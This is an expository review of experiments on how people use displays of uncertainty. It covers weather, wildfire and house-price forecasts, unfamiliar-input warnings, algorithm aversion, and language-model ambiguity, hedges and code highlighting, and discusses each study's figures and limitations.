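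A weather forecast can show a range of possible temperatures and also state how confident the forecaster is in that range. The range mostly describes variation in the outcome, while low confidence often reflects missing knowledge about the place or the model. Experiments with such forecasts test whether people can use both kinds of information at once, but they do not compare the two sources of uncertainty while holding the total constant.

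Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, asked 90 people to imagine managing aid for alpaca farmers in Peru. Alpacas need blankets when the night temperature drops below 32°F. Sending blankets cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000. Blankets were therefore worth sending when the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

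Each forecast showed the possible temperatures as 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. Participants could count the dots in the freezing range, and the best choice was to send blankets if there were at least four. They first saw 12 forecasts without any statement of confidence, then 36 with high, medium or low confidence. The instructions described epistemic uncertainty in ordinary language, explaining that forecasters might have low confidence because they had never forecast for a remote area before and lacked some of the information they needed.

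People became more cautious as the forecast's stated confidence fell. They took more risk than the 17% rule recommends when the forecast had no confidence statement, and less when it stated low confidence. But responses varied widely. About half of the participants (46 of 90) raised the average temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by less than 1°F when the forecast stated low confidence rather than none at all, while 17 others raised it by more than 2°F.

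Part of the change from no statement to low confidence may come from the order of the forecasts, because participants always saw the ones without a statement first. The comparison among high, medium and low confidence is more reliable because those forecasts appeared in random order.

It is also hard to tell whether low confidence made people *too* cautious. The 17% rule assumes that the dots show the chances accurately. With the experiment's standard deviation of 2°F, it recommends blankets whenever the average forecast is below 33.94°F. If low confidence means that the true standard deviation is 3°F, the threshold rises to 34.90°F, so some extra caution is correct. But "low confidence" has no numerical meaning, so nobody can calculate how much caution it justifies. A forecaster who can estimate the wider spread would help users more by drawing it.

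In a second experiment with another 90 people, Padilla and colleagues varied both the spread and the stated confidence. The spread had a larger effect than confidence on whether people sent blankets, but it barely changed how trustworthy they rated the forecasts. Those ratings depended more on confidence. People may therefore accept a wide spread as an honest description of the weather but take low confidence as a reason to distrust the forecaster.

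This is some evidence that people respond differently to variation than to missing knowledge. It also means that a study of trust and a study of decisions could reach opposite conclusions about which kind matters more. However, participants saw the spread as a picture and the confidence as text, and Padilla and colleagues point out that the picture may have affected decisions more because it was more noticeable.

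Some people seem to have had difficulty combining the spread with the confidence statement. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk when told that confidence was low than when told nothing about confidence. Inconsistent or extreme response patterns were most common when the spread was wide and the stated confidence was low.

### When low confidence makes people hesitate

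*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, which suggests that low confidence does not simply make people cautious. In three preregistered studies, 923 people acted as a grid operator. They saw a chart of predicted wind speed and decided whether to cut the power before winds above 50 miles per hour could start a wildfire.

The bonus payments made the best decision clear. A correct choice earned 5 cents, cutting the power always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on during dangerous winds cost 10 cents. If p is the probability of dangerous winds, the average payments in cents are:

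- cut the power: 5p − 2
- leave it on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Cutting the power is better when p is above 35%, so participants should have left it on at a 25% chance and cut it at 50% or 75%.

In the first study, with 296 people, some charts had a caption stating high or low forecaster confidence and others had no caption. Low confidence made people more likely to cut the power at a 25% chance, but less likely to cut it at 50% and 75%. High confidence made little difference except at 95%, where it slightly increased the already large share who cut the power.

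The results look more like general hesitation about what the forecast recommended than like people mentally widening the forecast. If wind speeds follow a bell curve, doubling the spread raises a 25% chance of dangerous winds to about 37%, leaves 50% unchanged and lowers 75% to about 63%. All three are above 35%, so someone who widened the forecast this way should cut the power in every case. That could justify the extra shut-offs at 25%, but not the drop in shut-offs at 50% and 75%. Someone who fell back on a belief that such winds are rare should have cut the power less often at 25% too.

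The hesitation cost participants money in this task. Fygenson and colleagues set the outcomes to match the chances in the charts, so dangerous winds followed 25% of the forecasts with a 25% chance. At that level, an unnecessary shut-off lost 2 cents on average. Leaving the power on lost an average of 3 cents at a 50% chance and 8 cents at 75%. Participants would have earned the most by ignoring the confidence statement. In real forecasting, low confidence may mean that the probabilities are wrong, so this result does not show that such statements are harmful in practice.

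Padilla and colleagues would probably not have detected this pattern in their main analysis. In their statistical model, low confidence could change the temperature at which people stopped sending blankets, but not how sharply decisions changed around that temperature. Hesitation would make that change more gradual, with more blankets sent on warm nights and fewer on cold ones. Padilla and colleagues did notice that decisions varied more when confidence was low, which would fit either hesitation or confusion.

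An epistemic warning in an AI display may make people less willing to act on advice that is still good enough to follow. In the earlier example of a doctor deciding whether to treat, every plausible probability of disease supported treatment, but a warning that the system lacks knowledge might still make the doctor hesitate. The display could reduce this risk by adding that treatment is the better option across that whole range of probabilities.

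The other two studies by Fygenson and colleagues, with more than 300 people each, tested whether designers can replace the caption with a visual cue. Some groups saw icons of varying blur, transparency or colour beside the confidence label, while others saw these effects on the forecast itself. Most versions changed decisions much as the text did. The exceptions were transparent icons and a dark blurred outline around the forecast, which had a larger effect below the decision threshold and a smaller one above it.

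Participants associated red, yellow and green more with danger than with uncertainty. Colouring an unfamiliar case red might therefore lead users to think the outcome is dangerous, when the system only lacks data about the case. The effects of medium and high confidence also did not differ consistently. This suggests that the four levels for each kind of uncertainty in the house-price display may be more than people can use, and that a simple warning for low confidence might work about as well.

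These studies don't vary the source of uncertainty while holding the total constant. Adding a statement of low confidence to a forecast with the same spread increases the total uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues cite the alpaca experiments as a sign that people may be able to distinguish sources of uncertainty. The experiments show that people can respond to both the spread and the stated confidence, but someone could do that by treating low confidence as a reason to be more uncertain overall.

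### Explaining an AI's doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to understand than separate levels. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Holstein and colleagues note in their literature review that performance improved too.

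Like an epistemic label, the phrase attributes the uncertainty to the system, but it doesn't give the cause. The question might be ambiguous, the medical evidence might be mixed, or the model might lack information that a doctor would have. The experiment therefore supports telling people that an answer is uncertain, but it doesn't show that they need to know why.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to testing whether reasons help. Roughly 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions did not differ significantly (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively). Self-reported reliance was also similar (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50).

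The same participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. As in the house-price experiments, the amount of uncertainty changed people's responses, while information about its source made no clear difference. But confidence was self-reported, and an explanation could change which advice people follow without changing their average confidence. If it made them more confident in correct advice and less confident in incorrect advice, the two changes could cancel out. Average confidence was slightly lower with incorrect advice in all three groups, but the gap was no larger for participants who saw the uncertainty explained (0.04 points) than for those who saw no explanation (0.16).

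## Related experiments: unfamiliar-input warnings and unpredictable tasks

Other experiments vary only one kind of uncertainty. Some give people AI advice on cases unlike the training data, with or without a warning. Others ask people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment in tasks that are more or less random. These experiments can show whether people notice that an AI is weaker on unfamiliar cases, whether a warning improves their decisions, and how they treat a good forecast of something that nobody can predict well. They cannot show whether people react differently to "random" and "unknown", because none of them compares the two. They also cannot show that naming the source works better than drawing a wider range.

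### Correcting an AI on unusual cases

Suppose an AI undervalues ordinary houses by $10,000 and very large ones by $60,000. A buyer who knows this should add $10,000 to its estimates for ordinary houses and $60,000 to its estimates for very large ones. If she adds $35,000 to every estimate, she will be $25,000 too high on ordinary houses and $25,000 too low on very large ones.

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which people made this sort of mistake. Some participants adjusted an AI's predictions for a mixture of ordinary and outlying cases, while others saw only one kind. People who saw the mixture adjusted both kinds too similarly, and their answers deviated 143% to 176% more from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

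People who saw only outlying cases evidently corrected the AI better, so the difficulty lay at least partly in knowing when to change the size of the correction, and a warning can help with that. In a second experiment, a message that a case's values were outliers cut the deviation by 35% on average. An "endorsement", a message that the values were ordinary, cut it by 28%, and the two together cut it by 49%. If participants without messages again started at 24,300 to 27,600, both messages would reduce their deviation to about 12,400 to 14,100, which is still larger than for people who saw only one kind of case.

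The endorsement should logically add nothing to the warning, because if every unfamiliar case carries a warning, a case without one must be familiar. The extra improvement suggests that people infer too little from the absence of a warning, although two messages may also be harder to overlook than one. A designer might therefore want to mark familiar cases as well as unfamiliar ones. This is riskier than only giving warnings, since the benchmark with red and white wines showed how often a system can miss an unfamiliar case that lies close to its training data.

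A third experiment found that the messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. A simple check that each variable is in range would catch such cases, but it would miss a small house in a rich area, where every value is ordinary and only the combination is rare.

Participants who saw the warning learned something specific about why the AI might be wrong, and their answers improved. This is stronger evidence for telling users about missing knowledge than the house-price experiments provide, because it measures error and not just reliance. Still, a message such as "the AI may be far off here" might have worked as well without giving a reason. The task was also one where larger corrections on outlying cases improved accuracy. A buyer who knows no more than the AI about very large houses could correct its estimate more after a warning and end up no closer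 to the price.

### Unfamiliar cases without a warning

Without a warning, users have to notice unfamiliar cases themselves. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how well people and an AI do together in that situation. They ran three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they judged which of five professions a person had from a short biography.

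The AI learned only from data on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and from biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases like those the AI had learned from and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies. Some groups saw the AI's prediction with the most important details highlighted in colour, and one of these groups could also change the details to see how the prediction changed. Other groups worked without AI predictions. The interface did not mark the unfamiliar cases or explain why the AI's predictions for them might be uncertain.

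None of the groups significantly outperformed the AI alone, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. The gap between the groups and the AI was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people working without AI help and for the AI on the same cases.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
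|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

By a rough estimate from these figures, a warning that led people to ignore the AI on every unfamiliar case would have raised accuracy on those cases by 0.9 percentage points in the pretrial task and lowered it by 1.6 and 8.2 points in the other two. Liu and colleagues had even chosen the split between familiar and unfamiliar cases to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible. As in the theory of deferral, the AI's accuracy matters only relative to the person's. A warning would be more useful if people responded by correcting particular mistakes instead of discarding the advice.

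The defendant tasks show how hard it is to predict human behaviour. For young defendants, people and the AI were each right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants were online workers, though, and judges might have done better.

People agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar defendants, by roughly 10 percentage points. In the pretrial task, agreement also fell in the groups that never saw the AI's predictions while making their own. Those participants cannot have been reacting to bad advice, so their judgments must have diverged from the AI's for some other reason. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that people who saw the predictions sensed the AI's weakness. In the reoffending task, the drop was not statistically significant in two of the three groups that saw the predictions.

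With biographies, agreement with the AI was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases, usually by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that short texts made people less sure of themselves, so they turned to the AI. If so, their self-doubt was misplaced, because people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones.

According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) also found that people relied on the AI more when the data differed from its training data, although the AI performed worse on such data. Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as a study of people who are aware of such a shift. Knowing that the data has changed gives users a general reason to doubt the AI, but it does not tell them which predictions are wrong.

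People are sometimes right to rely more on an AI even when its advice gets worse. Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar cases to 65% on unfamiliar ones, while a person's falls from 75% to 50%. The AI's advantage has grown from 5 points to 15, so the person should rely on it more. To find out whether people respond well to unfamiliar cases, an experiment has to measure how accurate they would be without the AI, as Liu and colleagues did.

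These results make it doubtful that people can notice an AI's blind spots unaided. People under-reacted in the experiment with outliers and relied more on the AI in Chiang and Yin's experiment, and the direction of their response varied across the three tasks Liu and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues propose showing how similar each case is to the training data.

### Unfamiliarity presented as "confidence"

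Health apps need unfamiliar-input warnings because their users take the photographs and recordings themselves. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) describe a model trained to identify skin lesions that classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion.

Their remedy was a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely an input resembled the training data. They scaled it so that 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. They called it a "confidence score" and defined it as how confident the model was in interpreting the input.

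In an online study, 192 people read 24 simulated results from apps for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, half of them with the score. They could also see or hear the input, and the interface listed every model's accuracy as 90%. Compared with no score, a high score increased trust in the result (effect size 0.475, on a correlation scale where 0 means no effect) and a low score reduced it (0.317). Willingness to make a medical decision changed in the same directions, but less (0.200 and 0.158).

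Park and colleagues conclude that the score led people towards the right decisions. But they measured willingness to act in hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge that the answers had no consequences. The study does show that people notice such a score and adjust their trust to it.

Users learned only part of why the AI was uncertain, and the name "confidence" could mislead them about the rest. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a mole might resemble the training images and score 95, even if the mole's appearance fits two diagnoses equally well. A user could easily mistake that score for a 95% chance that the diagnosis was correct. An epistemic measure with a general name can therefore hide aleatoric uncertainty. A label such as "similarity to the photos this app learned from" would be more accurate. Radensky and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their alert for children's X-rays separate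 from the confidence figure.

High scores would also have been common for some inputs on which the models did badly. On skin images from another collection, accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the better of the two detectors behind the score flagged only 26% of the images. The other three quarters would have scored at least 90. On lung recordings from a different dataset, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%, and the better detector flagged 46%. More than half would have had a score of 90 or more beside a diagnosis that was almost certainly wrong. Participants in the user study did not encounter this failure, because the familiar inputs had high scores and the unfamiliar ones had low scores.

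The score might still help people take better photographs. After reading the results for each app, participants looked at five new inputs and picked the ones they thought would score highly. Park and colleagues measured how well the picks matched the correct set by dividing the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this success may be common sense, since people might know without training that a skin-cancer app needs a picture of a lesion. But a user who learns that a photograph is unsuitable can retake it, and in theory knowing the source of uncertainty is valuable because it allows actions like this.

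A newer experiment varied the reason for the AI's errors while keeping its stated confidence low for all of them. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to check an AI that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Participants had 18 seconds to correct each grid of 15 photographs. Every grid contained five errors, each marked with a yellow border that meant confidence below 80%. The errors were mislabelled photographs of cats and dogs for one group, and of other small mammals, such as squirrels, for the other.

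All participants knew that the AI could not classify other animals, so those who saw the squirrels could work out why it was unsure. They rated how the AI worked as clearer (p = 0.039) and made corrections faster, but they corrected fewer errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to rely on the AI.

This experiment only approximates a comparison of epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. A clear photograph of a cat has a definite answer, so an error on it need not involve any randomness. The groups also saw different photographs and had to make different corrections, which could explain the difference in performance.

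### Why people reject good forecasts of random outcomes

Improving an AI or consulting someone better informed can reduce errors on unfamiliar cases. But when an outcome is largely random, even the best forecast will often be wrong, and people seem reluctant to accept this. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found, across nine studies with 4,820 participants in total, that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the task was more unpredictable.

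In some of the studies, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. As the researchers raised the uncertainty, more people chose their own predictions. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, this happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect mattered more.

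Dietvorst and Bharti explain the choice by *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between being exactly right and off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. One simple model sets discomfort equal to the square root of the error, which makes the first difference 1.41 and the second 0.30.

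The roof example shows how this can make a worse forecast more attractive. Half the houses sell for 240,000 dollars and half for 360,000, so an AI with no record of the roofs predicts 300,000 each time and is always off by 60,000. A buyer who also hasn't seen the roofs guesses more boldly, sometimes 230,000 and sometimes 370,000, and is off by 10,000 half the time and by 130,000 the other half. If the AI had records of the roofs and the buyer had seen them, the AI would be exactly right and the buyer would be off by 10,000 each time. The table gives the errors in thousands of dollars.

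| Situation | Forecaster | Possible errors | Average error | Average felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof unknown | AI | 60 | 60 | 7.7 |
| Roof unknown | Buyer | 10 or 130 | 70 | 7.3 |
| Roof known | AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roof known | Buyer | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |

The AI has the lower average error in both situations. Someone who minimises how bad errors feel will use it when the roof is known and reject it when the roof is unknown. Her attitude to error is the same in both situations, so her choice changes only because the price is less predictable when the roof is unknown.

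The same pattern appeared when people chose between two forecasting models. A general dislike of machines could also explain why people prefer their own forecasts, but not why they prefer one model over another. Chicago Booth describes experiments in which two models performed equally well on average, and participants preferred the one with more very close forecasts and more wide misses. In another experiment, participants would pay extra for better odds of an exactly right forecast, although their expected earnings stayed the same.

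Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of an error. The bold buyer has the right strategy in a competition that rewards only the closest guess. But a shop manager who orders far too much stock has to pay for all of it, and an occasional perfect order may not make up for the loss. Chicago Booth's account cites unnecessary inventory costs as one risk for managers who bypass the better algorithm.

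Later work supports the explanation. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies, with varied methods and materials, in which people often cared more about being right than about how wrong they would be on average. Dietvorst was one of the original researchers, so these studies are not an independent replication. They also concern single-number predictions, such as a high temperature of 66 degrees. People may judge ranges differently, because a range that contains the outcome can count as "right" even when its midpoint is far away. A display that leads with the range might therefore lose fewer users in unpredictable tasks, but these experiments do not test that.

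### The risk of sending users to a worse judge

An aleatoric label could be harmful for the same reason. This is an inference, since Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable the task was, not the wording of a display. A buyer who reads "similar houses sell at very different prices" learns that the AI is unlikely to be nearly perfect. If she thinks an estate agent might still name the exact price, she may follow the agent, even if the agent's average error is larger. In the roof example, choosing the bold forecaster over the AI would increase the average error by 10,000 dollars per house.

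A wide range also shows that the AI may be far off, so the label adds to the risk only if it makes a near-perfect answer seem even less likely. The stronger effect of aleatoric uncertainty in the insurance-cost experiment fits this account, but it also fits the other explanations.

The label could instead help users avoid the mistake. If a price is unpredictable, it is unpredictable for the estate agent too, so a buyer who understands this has less reason to switch to the agent. The participants who kept choosing their own predictions apparently did not apply that reasoning to themselves. A designer could add the sentence "Nobody can predict this price closely from the available information," but it would be wrong if the agent had more information, for example from inspecting the roof.

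An epistemic label might put people off less if they think the system will improve. Dietvorst suggests that people may see machine-learning algorithms as more capable of near-perfect forecasts because these algorithms can improve over time, although he had not studied this when he said so. Future improvement is irrelevant to the buyer, who has to decide using the current estimate.

Reporting track records might not solve the problem, because participants rejected the algorithm even when they knew it was better on average. Showing how often each forecaster comes close could make the problem worse, since the buyer in the roof example is within 10,000 dollars half the time and the AI never is. Comparing the financial losses from following each forecaster would fit the decision better. To test the effect of the aleatoric label, an experiment could give all participants the same AI estimate and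 range, add the label for half of them, and let everyone switch to a human forecaster with a larger average error.

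## Language models: ambiguous questions, several valid answers and missing knowledge

A system that values houses always answers the same question, and each house has one sale price. A chatbot answers whatever people type, so its uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question or from a question with several good answers. The words "random" and "unknown" do not distinguish these cases, although each calls for a different reply.

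### Four reasons a language model can be unsure

*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Two, "outcome variability" and "model uncertainty", correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Driving time across Manhattan is an example of outcome variability because it changes with traffic, so a good reply gives a range such as 20 to 45 minutes. The third kind, "prompt ambiguity", arises when a question has more than one meaning.

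A language model can also be unsure because several answers are valid or because its sources conflict. Leaving aside random outcomes such as traffic, that makes four cases:

| Why the model is unsure | Example question | Helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | "What is this car's average fuel economy?" | "Do you mean in the city or on the highway?" |
| Several answers are valid | "What should I call the variable that counts customers?" | "Either customer_count or num_customers would work." |
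| Its sources conflict | "Who said that a pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity?" | "One source credits Winston Churchill. Another credits a Cardiff clergyman, F. W. Cole." |
| It does not know | "How much cargo space does the 2024 version of this car have?" | "I don't know. My training data end in 2023." |

More training data would not clarify the fuel-economy question, so by the usual definition its uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose the car gets 30 miles per gallon in the city and 40 on the highway, and people who ask are equally likely to mean either. Every model in an ensemble could have learned both figures and still give each a probability of 1/2, so the entropy formula would class all the uncertainty as aleatoric. A user who saw the label "random" might give up on a question that adding "city" or "highway" would settle. The uncertainty about the variable name would get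 the same label, but in that case the user can take the first suggestion.

A single question can also involve several kinds of uncertainty. If someone asks how long it takes to get from New York to London by train, they may mean London, Ontario, or they may have typed "train" instead of "plane". If they mean a flight to London in the UK, the model may have no data on flight times and have to estimate from the distance. Even a good estimate should be a range, because winds and delays vary.

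Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to detect the kinds of uncertainty automatically in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They could not distinguish them using the probability of the model's chosen answer, but the probabilities of its five most likely answers were more informative. For an ambiguous question, such as one asking for a car's cargo space without saying whether the rear seats were folded, these probabilities had two peaks about half the time. For a fictional car they were low and flat, and for a delivery time they clustered around a plausible value. The paper describes these shapes but does not measure how often a system could use them to identify the right source.

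### How a conversation changes the kind of uncertainty

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to rethink uncertainty for chatbots and other language-model agents. Part of their argument is about conflicting definitions and overlapping estimates in simpler systems. The part specific to chatbots would hold even if researchers fixed both problems.

When a user has asked only about fuel economy, no amount of training would reveal which figure they want, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask, and the user's reply may contain the answer. The uncertainty was therefore reducible from the start, which makes it look epistemic. If the user replies that they don't mind which, it becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the label depends on what the modeller intends to reduce. In a chat,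 the label then changes whenever the system decides to ask another question or to stop asking.

They propose to treat an underspecified request as a source of its own. Their formula adds up over the tasks a user might have in mind, and the same sum works for the possible meanings of a question:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | meaning) × P(meaning | question).

In the car example, the model is certain of the answer for each meaning, so all the uncertainty is about which meaning the user intended, and the system should ask them. If the meaning were clear but the model's probability were spread over many answers, the system should search for information instead.

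Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for instance, depends on the country. Even a model with perfect knowledge of films couldn't determine which date the user wants if the user didn't name a country.

They object more to the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" than to telling users the source. They want chatbots to say which answers are possible, why they are unsure between them and what would settle the matter, which would tell users more about the source than a two-way label does. They also accept that the two terms remain useful when developers choose training data, and that a number is better when another program reads the output. They expect explanations in words to help people make better decisions, but they did not test this. In *Uncertainty Quantification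 in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that research still concentrates on single questions and should move to interactive agents.

### Clarifying questions and visible interpretations

A clarifying question can serve the same purpose as a label naming the source of uncertainty. It tells users that the uncertainty comes from their request and how to resolve it.

Suppose the user loses 10 points when the system misinterprets a question and 1 point when they have to answer a clarifying question. If the most likely meaning has probability p, guessing loses 10 × (1 − p) points on average, so the system should ask only when p is below 0.9. Giving both fuel-economy figures might lose even fewer points, but a list gets tedious when a question has many possible meanings. Kirchhof and colleagues warn against asking so many questions that the user loses interest, covering every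 possibility in one long or vague answer, and silently assuming the missing information.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it. The person sees the finished pattern but not the 24 pieces, some of which look alike. "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left" sounds clear to someone who doesn't know there are two pink spirals.

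The researchers tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the instructions became vaguer, the models spread their stated probabilities over more pieces, as they should. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models often chose a single lookalike instead of the target, with almost as much confidence. When the models saw the pieces as images, they asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model. Clarifying questions therefore help only when the model notices that it needs to ask one.

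Poelitz and colleagues then tested how people respond when the AI's message reveals more. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the instructor's side. For each of the AI's moves, they chose to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. All five groups saw the same moves.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
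| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Plus the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Plus the description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped a great deal without expressing any doubt, because a person thinking of one pink spiral could notice that the AI had picked the other. A chatbot could also state its interpretation, as in "Highway fuel economy: 40 miles per gallon."

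The hedges, which are expressions of doubt, helped further when the researchers used the correct answers, which a real system would not have, to place them on about half of the wrong moves. When the researchers placed the hedges by the AI's stated uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct. People accepted those 13 moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description.

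The AI was right on only about 36% of the moves in this study, so general suspicion was a good policy. At that rate, people who saw only the description made the right choice (accepting a correct move or not accepting a wrong one) roughly 56% of the time, and people who also saw the AI's own hedges did so 54% of the time. If the AI had been right on 80% of moves and people had reacted in the same way, the figures would have been about 71% and 58%. People who saw only the original message would then have made the right choice 68% of the time, so the poorly placed hedges would have hurt more than the description helped.

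The experiment varied whether a hedge appeared and on which moves, but not the reason for the doubt. Participants said what they would do but could not continue the puzzle. The experiment does show that seeing an interpretation can help people catch a misunderstanding, a more specific benefit than making them cautious.

### Separating harmless variety from likely errors

Language models write one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. They give each possible next token a probability based on the surrounding text. Some coding tools highlight low-probability tokens so programmers can check them.

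This measure mixes two things. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of three good names for a new variable and 10% to bad names. If it picks a good name, the probability it gave to everything else is

70% = 60% (the other good names) + 10% (bad names).

A highlight based on the 70% would suggest a serious risk of error, but only the 10% gives the programmer reason to worry. A mistake the model made with high confidence would not be highlighted.

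Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this measure with the likelihood that a programmer would edit a token, which is closer to what programmers need. Thirty programmers at one technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI coding model from 2022. One program had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had likely edits highlighted. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same programs and marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same number of characters across the three programs (205 and 203).

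| Average per program | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People finished faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones (p = 0.003). Compared with no highlights, the likely-edit highlights had only a marginally significant advantage in speed (p = 0.066), but a clearer one in the amount of new code people wrote (p = 0.010). The differences in accuracy were not significant. The time limit may have hidden part of the effect on speed, because 70% of attempts without highlights or with low-probability ones reached it, compared with 44% of attempts with likely-edit highlights.

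For example, a programmer only had to delete a stray "0" for one of the programs to pass its tests. The likely-edit method highlighted only that character, while the low-probability method highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return".

This was close to the best case for likely-edit highlights, because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code. It would also miss errors that programmers usually overlook, and no highlight can mark a line that is missing. Several participants nevertheless assumed that unhighlighted code was correct.

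Neither kind of highlight showed programmers why the model was unsure. One participant complained, "I do not know if I need to delete it." The experiment varied the measure of uncertainty and where the highlights appeared, so it did not test source labels. It still suggests that designers could leave a harmless source of uncertainty out of the display instead of labelling it. For written answers, a system can generate several and group those with the same meaning before it calculates uncertainty. Differences in wording then no longer count as uncertainty, but differences in meaning between valid answers still would.

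*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) also varied where uncertainty appears. It gave 192 people a chatbot's answers to hard medical questions, with uncertainty shown for each word, for each reasoning step, for the whole answer, or not at all. None of the displays identified the source of the uncertainty. The word-level display used token probabilities, like the unhelpful highlights in the coding experiment. It raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% without improving accuracy (65% with it and 66% without). People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step followed fewer links and ran fewer web searches, perhaps because reading the display felt like checking the answer. The three displays used different measures and graphics, so placement may not explain all the differences in results.

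### Explaining a conflict in the evidence

The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes closer to isolating the effect of explaining the source. Everyone saw the same verdicts and certainty percentages, but only some people read a reason for the uncertainty. The explanations made no significant difference to confidence or trust. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report the rest of the results.

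The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong on half of them. One group read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted. Another read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

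| Outcome | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Made the appropriate choice | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

A choice counts as appropriate if the person used a right verdict or rejected a wrong one, and the figures for appropriate choices are calculated here from the first two rows. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16), and this effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts (p = 0.91). The explanations therefore did not detectably improve appropriate reliance. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

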